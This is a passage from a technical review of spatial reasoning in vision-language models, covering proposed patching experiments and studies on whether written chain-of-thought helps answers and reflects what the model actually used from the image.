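The researchers test the puzzle only in text, where "position" means a place in a list, so the results don't show that photographs teach a model to store a cup's location at the word "cup". The results do make the general idea credible, because they show that a transformer can keep its answers to familiar prompts while further training changes the links behind those answers.

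### Testing for the route during training

An experiment on vision-language models would need one architecture, controlled training data and paired patching at several points in training. LLaVA-1.5 is a good candidate because its training data and procedure are public. Palacios and colleagues repeated its second training stage on four GPUs, so a university group could afford it.

Researchers would start every run from the same model, just after the adapter stage, and use the same general mixture of examples. They would then add an equal number of extra questions in one of three forms:

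- "Where is the cup in the image?" and similar questions about photographs
- the same question about single shapes on a white background
- "What is the shape of the object in the image?" about those same synthetic pictures

The last version makes white backgrounds familiar without giving the model practice in locating objects. If the model moves to the direct pathway only after such practice, familiarity with the pictures isn't the reason. All the extra location questions would need the same wording and a balanced set of answers, given how much balance affected the results of Rizzoli and colleagues.

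At each checkpoint, the researchers would use paired patching to measure how often the answer follows the question tokens, separately for shapes and photographs. If, for example, the share for shapes stayed near 90% after extra training on photographs but fell to 10% after extra training on shapes, the training data would have changed the route. If the share stayed the same while accuracy rose, the data would only have made the model better at using the route it already had.

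The checkpoints should be closest together at the beginning. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) tracked a few image tokens that acquire unusually large values in the language model. These values were absent while only the adapter was being trained, appeared early in the next stage and then changed little. Most of the gains in Zhang, Liao and colleagues' probes also came within the first three checkpoints. If pathways form as quickly, comparing only the start and end of training would not show how they form.

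Paired patching requires the model to answer both items in a pair correctly, so a better model would add harder pairs to the analysis and could appear to change its route for that reason alone. The researchers should compare runs on the pairs that all of them get right. They should also repeat each run with different random starting conditions, since Buzeta and colleagues found that their image-trained models learned two different ways of matching content. They would also have to patch the template markers separately.

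A further run could replace Vicuna with a Qwen3 language model and keep LLaVA's data. If that model read single shapes directly, as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 do, the LLaVA exception would be due more to the language model than to the training pictures.

An easier first step would be to run paired patching on two versions of Qwen2-VL, one given extra training on synthetic shapes and the other on balanced photographs. The two versions have the same architecture and received the same amount of extra training, and their accuracy on COCO photographs is almost the same (60% and 61%, respectively). Comparing them would be a fairer test of the route than any comparison between model families.

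## When the model writes text before it answers

The question tokens can hold the cup's position without the model writing any text. But if the user asks for a description or step-by-step reasoning, the model can also write the position in a sentence and use that sentence to answer. In this case, the model locates the object through text in the literal sense.

### How a written word can carry a position

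Suppose the cup is on the left of the desk, and the model writes "The laptop is in the middle. The cup is on the right. Answer:" before it answers. Each written word becomes a token at the end of the sequence, and while the model processes that token it can read the image, the question and everything it has written so far. Let $W$ be the written tokens and $x_a$ the position from which the model predicts the answer, here the colon. The new route needs two sets of links:

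$$r_{I \to W} = \{(x_i, x_w) : x_i \in I,\ x_w \in W\}, \qquad r_{W \to a} = \{(x_w, x_a) : x_w \in W\}$$

The written tokens can also get the position from the question tokens, so the text-mediated pathway may supply the sentence.

In this example, the model makes its mistake at the second "the" of "The cup is on the", where it predicts "right". That word then becomes part of the input. At the colon, the image tokens still show a cup on the left, and the question token "cup" may hold "left" as well. The model answers "right" if it follows its own sentence and "left" if it goes back to the image, which it could do through either of the two original pathways.

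A written token's hidden state can also contain information from the image. The hidden state for "right" starts as that word's vector, but later layers can add the cup's true position. Researchers can separate the word from the rest of the hidden state by keeping the written words fixed and changing the picture.

### Supplying the start of the answer

In the paired patching experiments, starting the reply with "The cup is located at the" did not change the preferred routes. Salazar and colleagues call this a proxy for longer answers. It does test one relevant step, where the model writes a direction in a sentence.

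This test is still a weak substitute for free writing because it stops at the direction word, before the model has written a "left" or "right" that could be wrong or that it could use as evidence. The researchers also patched the added words together with the question's words, so the result doesn't show which group supplied the position.

### Whether writing first improves accuracy

Cui and colleagues compared one-word answers with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step in writing. They tested both on the same 440 questions about spatial relations in COCO photographs. With chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 75.2%, while Gemma-3-4B's fell from 52.7% to 46.4%. The reported rates imply that about 115 of Qwen's answers changed from wrong to right and about 48 from right to wrong. For Gemma, about 74 changed from wrong to right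 and about 102 from right to wrong.

Gemma often described the scene correctly and then gave the answer for the wrong object. In one case it wrote that the giraffe was above the bird and answered "above", although the question asked about the bird. This error is less likely when the question is about a single object, since there is no second object to confuse it with.

Across more models, written reasoning tends to lower scores slightly. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that scores fell by about 3% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. Scores for five GPT models, up to GPT-5, changed by at most 1.2 points in either direction. The choice of prompt can distort such comparisons. GThinker, a model trained to reason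 in writing, dropped from 62.5% to 39.4% without its usual prompt, largely because it produced malformed output.

The form of the text may matter too. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Dual-Path Reasoning in Spatial Vision Language Models*, trained one model to reason either in ordinary sentences or by first writing the 3D coordinates of the relevant objects. On SPAR-Bench, a set of spatial questions, it scored 60.5% with sentences and 61.9% with coordinates. The gain was larger for comparing distances within a single picture, from 75.0% to 80.0%. But in the coordinate mode, the prompt marks each object's region in the image, so the model doesn't have to find the object from its name.

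On benchmarks unlike its training data, the same model often did better without written reasoning. On the spatial part of BLINK, it scored 87.4% with direct answers and 80.4% with reasoning. On RealWorldQA, it scored 64.6% with direct answers and 59.5% with reasoning. Ji and colleagues describe direct answers as significantly better on CVBench too, but they report scores of 88.1% with direct answers and 88.5% with reasoning.

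Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, offers an account of why the effect changes sign. Let $D$ be the accuracy of direct answers, $C$ the accuracy after writing, and $W$ the share of written relations that are true. Then

$$C - D = (W - D) + A$$

where $A$ is what the model gains or loses between its sentence and its answer. For InternVL3-8B on one set of overlapping shapes, 76.9% of the written relations were true, compared with 64.5% of the direct answers, a gain of 12.4 points. The model then lost 6.3 points by drawing the wrong answer from its text, which left it about 6 points ahead.

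The equation holds by definition, so its terms have to be measured before it can explain anything. On questions about which of two things in a photograph is closer, $A$ was small, and $W - D$ alone predicted the effect of writing to within 1.3 points on average across 13 combinations of model and benchmark. The written relation was less accurate than the direct answer in 11 of the 13.

### Whether the answer follows the text

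Writing before answering can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the text's content. For example, the extra length might weaken the model's access to the image. Zhang tested this by inserting neutral text as long as the model's reasoning. When that text was in its own completed turn, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering in all eight models. Showing the image again after the real reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points.

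The more direct test keeps the model's reasoning and mirrors the photograph. Each of the 151 photographs came with a question about whether one object was to the left or right of another. The model wrote its reasoning about the original, Zhang removed the concluding sentence, and the model then chose an answer with either the original or the mirrored picture in view. The image effect is

$$E = P(y \mid v, R) - P(y \mid v', R)$$

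where $v$ is the original, $v'$ its mirror image, $R$ the written text and $y$ the correct answer for the original. In percentage points, $E$ is 100 if the answer always follows the image and 0 if the image makes no difference.

| Model | No written text | Own text, conclusion removed | Own text in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.8 | 3.3 | 19.9 |
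| Phi-3.5-Vision | 55.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 55.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 81.5 | 10.6 | 20.5 |
| Mean | 69.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

Mirroring the photograph changes the image tokens, and the model recomputes the states of the question tokens and the written tokens. All three can therefore encode the new arrangement of the objects, and only the written words stay the same. The answer still hardly changes, so in these models the written words affect it more than both the direct and the text-mediated pathways do.

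The seven models also wrote 125 relations that were false for the original photograph, and they corrected none of them with that photograph still in view. This result counters the possible objection that a sensible reasoner ought to trust its own notes and that nobody swaps the picture in ordinary use.

Knockout experiments support this. When Zhang stopped every text position from reading the image, 27% to 54% of direct answers changed, but only 2% to 9% of answers that came after written reasoning did. Blocking the last written relation changed 10% to 24% of the answers that came after reasoning. Most stayed the same, presumably because the rest of the text repeats or implies the relation.

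Zhang also edited what the models wrote when asked which of two overlapping shapes in a drawing was in front. When Zhang replaced the first written claim with the true one and let the model continue, accuracy rose 14 to 35 points above direct answering in five of six models. Accuracy fell by 12 points in the sixth, Molmo-7B-D, because it often mishandled the wording of the inserted claim. In Qwen3-VL-32B, a true first claim led to 99.2% correct answers and a false one to 17.6%.

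Deleting the first claim didn't help, since the models went on to make new mistakes at a similar rate. Correcting it but keeping the rest of the old text didn't help much either. After that edit, accuracy was between 0% and 16.5% on questions that the models had got wrong only after writing. The first claim evidently affects the answer through the sentences that follow from it.

These tests concern relations between two objects, and the edits used only synthetic drawings. No comparable test has changed written coordinates, or a sentence such as "The cup is on the right" before a question about that cup alone. When Ji and colleagues trained a version of their model without a reward for accurate coordinates, the error in its written positions grew by 73%, but its SPAR-Bench score fell only from 60.6% to 59.9%. The answers may not depend much on the coordinates, or a rough position may be enough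 for most of the questions. Changing one written coordinate and nothing else would distinguish these explanations.

### From the object's name to the written answer

Wang and Xu's steering experiments do cover single objects, because the models have to say which quadrant of a photograph an object is in. With a prompt to answer with only a letter, changing the position stored at the object's name shifted the answer in all ten models. With "Let's think step by step", the shift was close to zero in eight of them. With a prompt to describe where the object is, the shift returned in all ten and was 2 to 40 percentage points larger than with a random vector.

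Wang and Xu interpret this to mean that step-by-step prompts close a route that visual descriptions keep open. This is hard to judge because the measurement compares the letters A to D as candidates for the next token, but a model about to write a paragraph of reasoning won't give its answer in that token.

Their follow-up tests suggest that the position still affects the answer. In three models, they let the reasoning run until the answer letter was due, then changed the state at the object's name, and the score for the target quadrant rose in all three. In three models that performed well with step-by-step prompts, steering before the reasoning began also lowered the accuracy of the final answer by 13 to 16 points. The stored position could have shaped the written sentences, or the model could have read it again at the end. Holding the sentences fixed while changing the object word would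 distinguish between these explanations.

### Models that go back to the image

Some newer closed models follow the image when it contradicts their earlier text. Zhang gave six models their own earlier reasoning about a difficult drawing of overlapping shapes, then showed them either the same drawing or one with the opposite shape in front. The image effect was 74 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 90 for GPT-6-Astra and 92 for Gemini-4-Argon. For Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, it was between 1 and 4 points, similar to the open models.

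The three models that stayed with their text were also the three that Zhang ran with hidden reasoning switched off. Claude produced hidden reasoning on every changed drawing, so it may have written a new description and followed that rather than reading the image directly at the answer position. GPT-6-Astra is a partial counterexample, because on an easier set it used no hidden reasoning for 59 pairs and still followed the image in all of them. However, the model, not the experimenter, determined which pairs those were.

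Looking at the image again doesn't always correct a mistake. Claude's own sentence was false for 17 of the original drawings, and the reported effect implies that at least nine of its answers about those drawings stayed wrong.

### Whether the text reports what the model used

If a model writes "The cup is on the right" and relies on that sentence to answer, the sentence accurately shows what the answer was directly based on, even when the cup is on the left. But it may poorly reflect what the model had taken from the image. In three models, Zhang trained probes on the hidden state at the word that stated which shape was in front. The probes recovered the true order with 88% to 93% accuracy, including where the text stated the opposite. The correct order was therefore available while the model was writing, but steering along the probe's direction did not improve overall accuracy, so the model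 may not have been using it.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a case in which a model attended to the food items that differed between two images but wrote that they were identical. The paper treats this as definitive proof that the model ignored a valid visual signal, but attention to the right region doesn't show that the model extracted the difference.

Kancheti and colleagues replaced the pictures with plain grey images and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly, but 43.4% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Another model, ViGoRL, wrote coordinates for a cave in the grey image and concluded that the cave was below the trees, so precise coordinates in a description don't show that the model located anything.

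*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) describes a test for models that zoom in on part of a picture as they reason. The test changes the written reasoning while keeping the crop, then substitutes a crop from the wrong place while keeping the text, and measures how much the answer changes each time. For a question about location, this would show whether the model relies on the crop or on what it wrote about it.

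How much a model depends on the text it writes also varies with training. Ji and colleagues trained one version of their model by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. It scored 65.3% on the SAT benchmark, slightly above the 64.7% of a version that had seen such examples, but its reasoning was often illogical or contradicted its answer.
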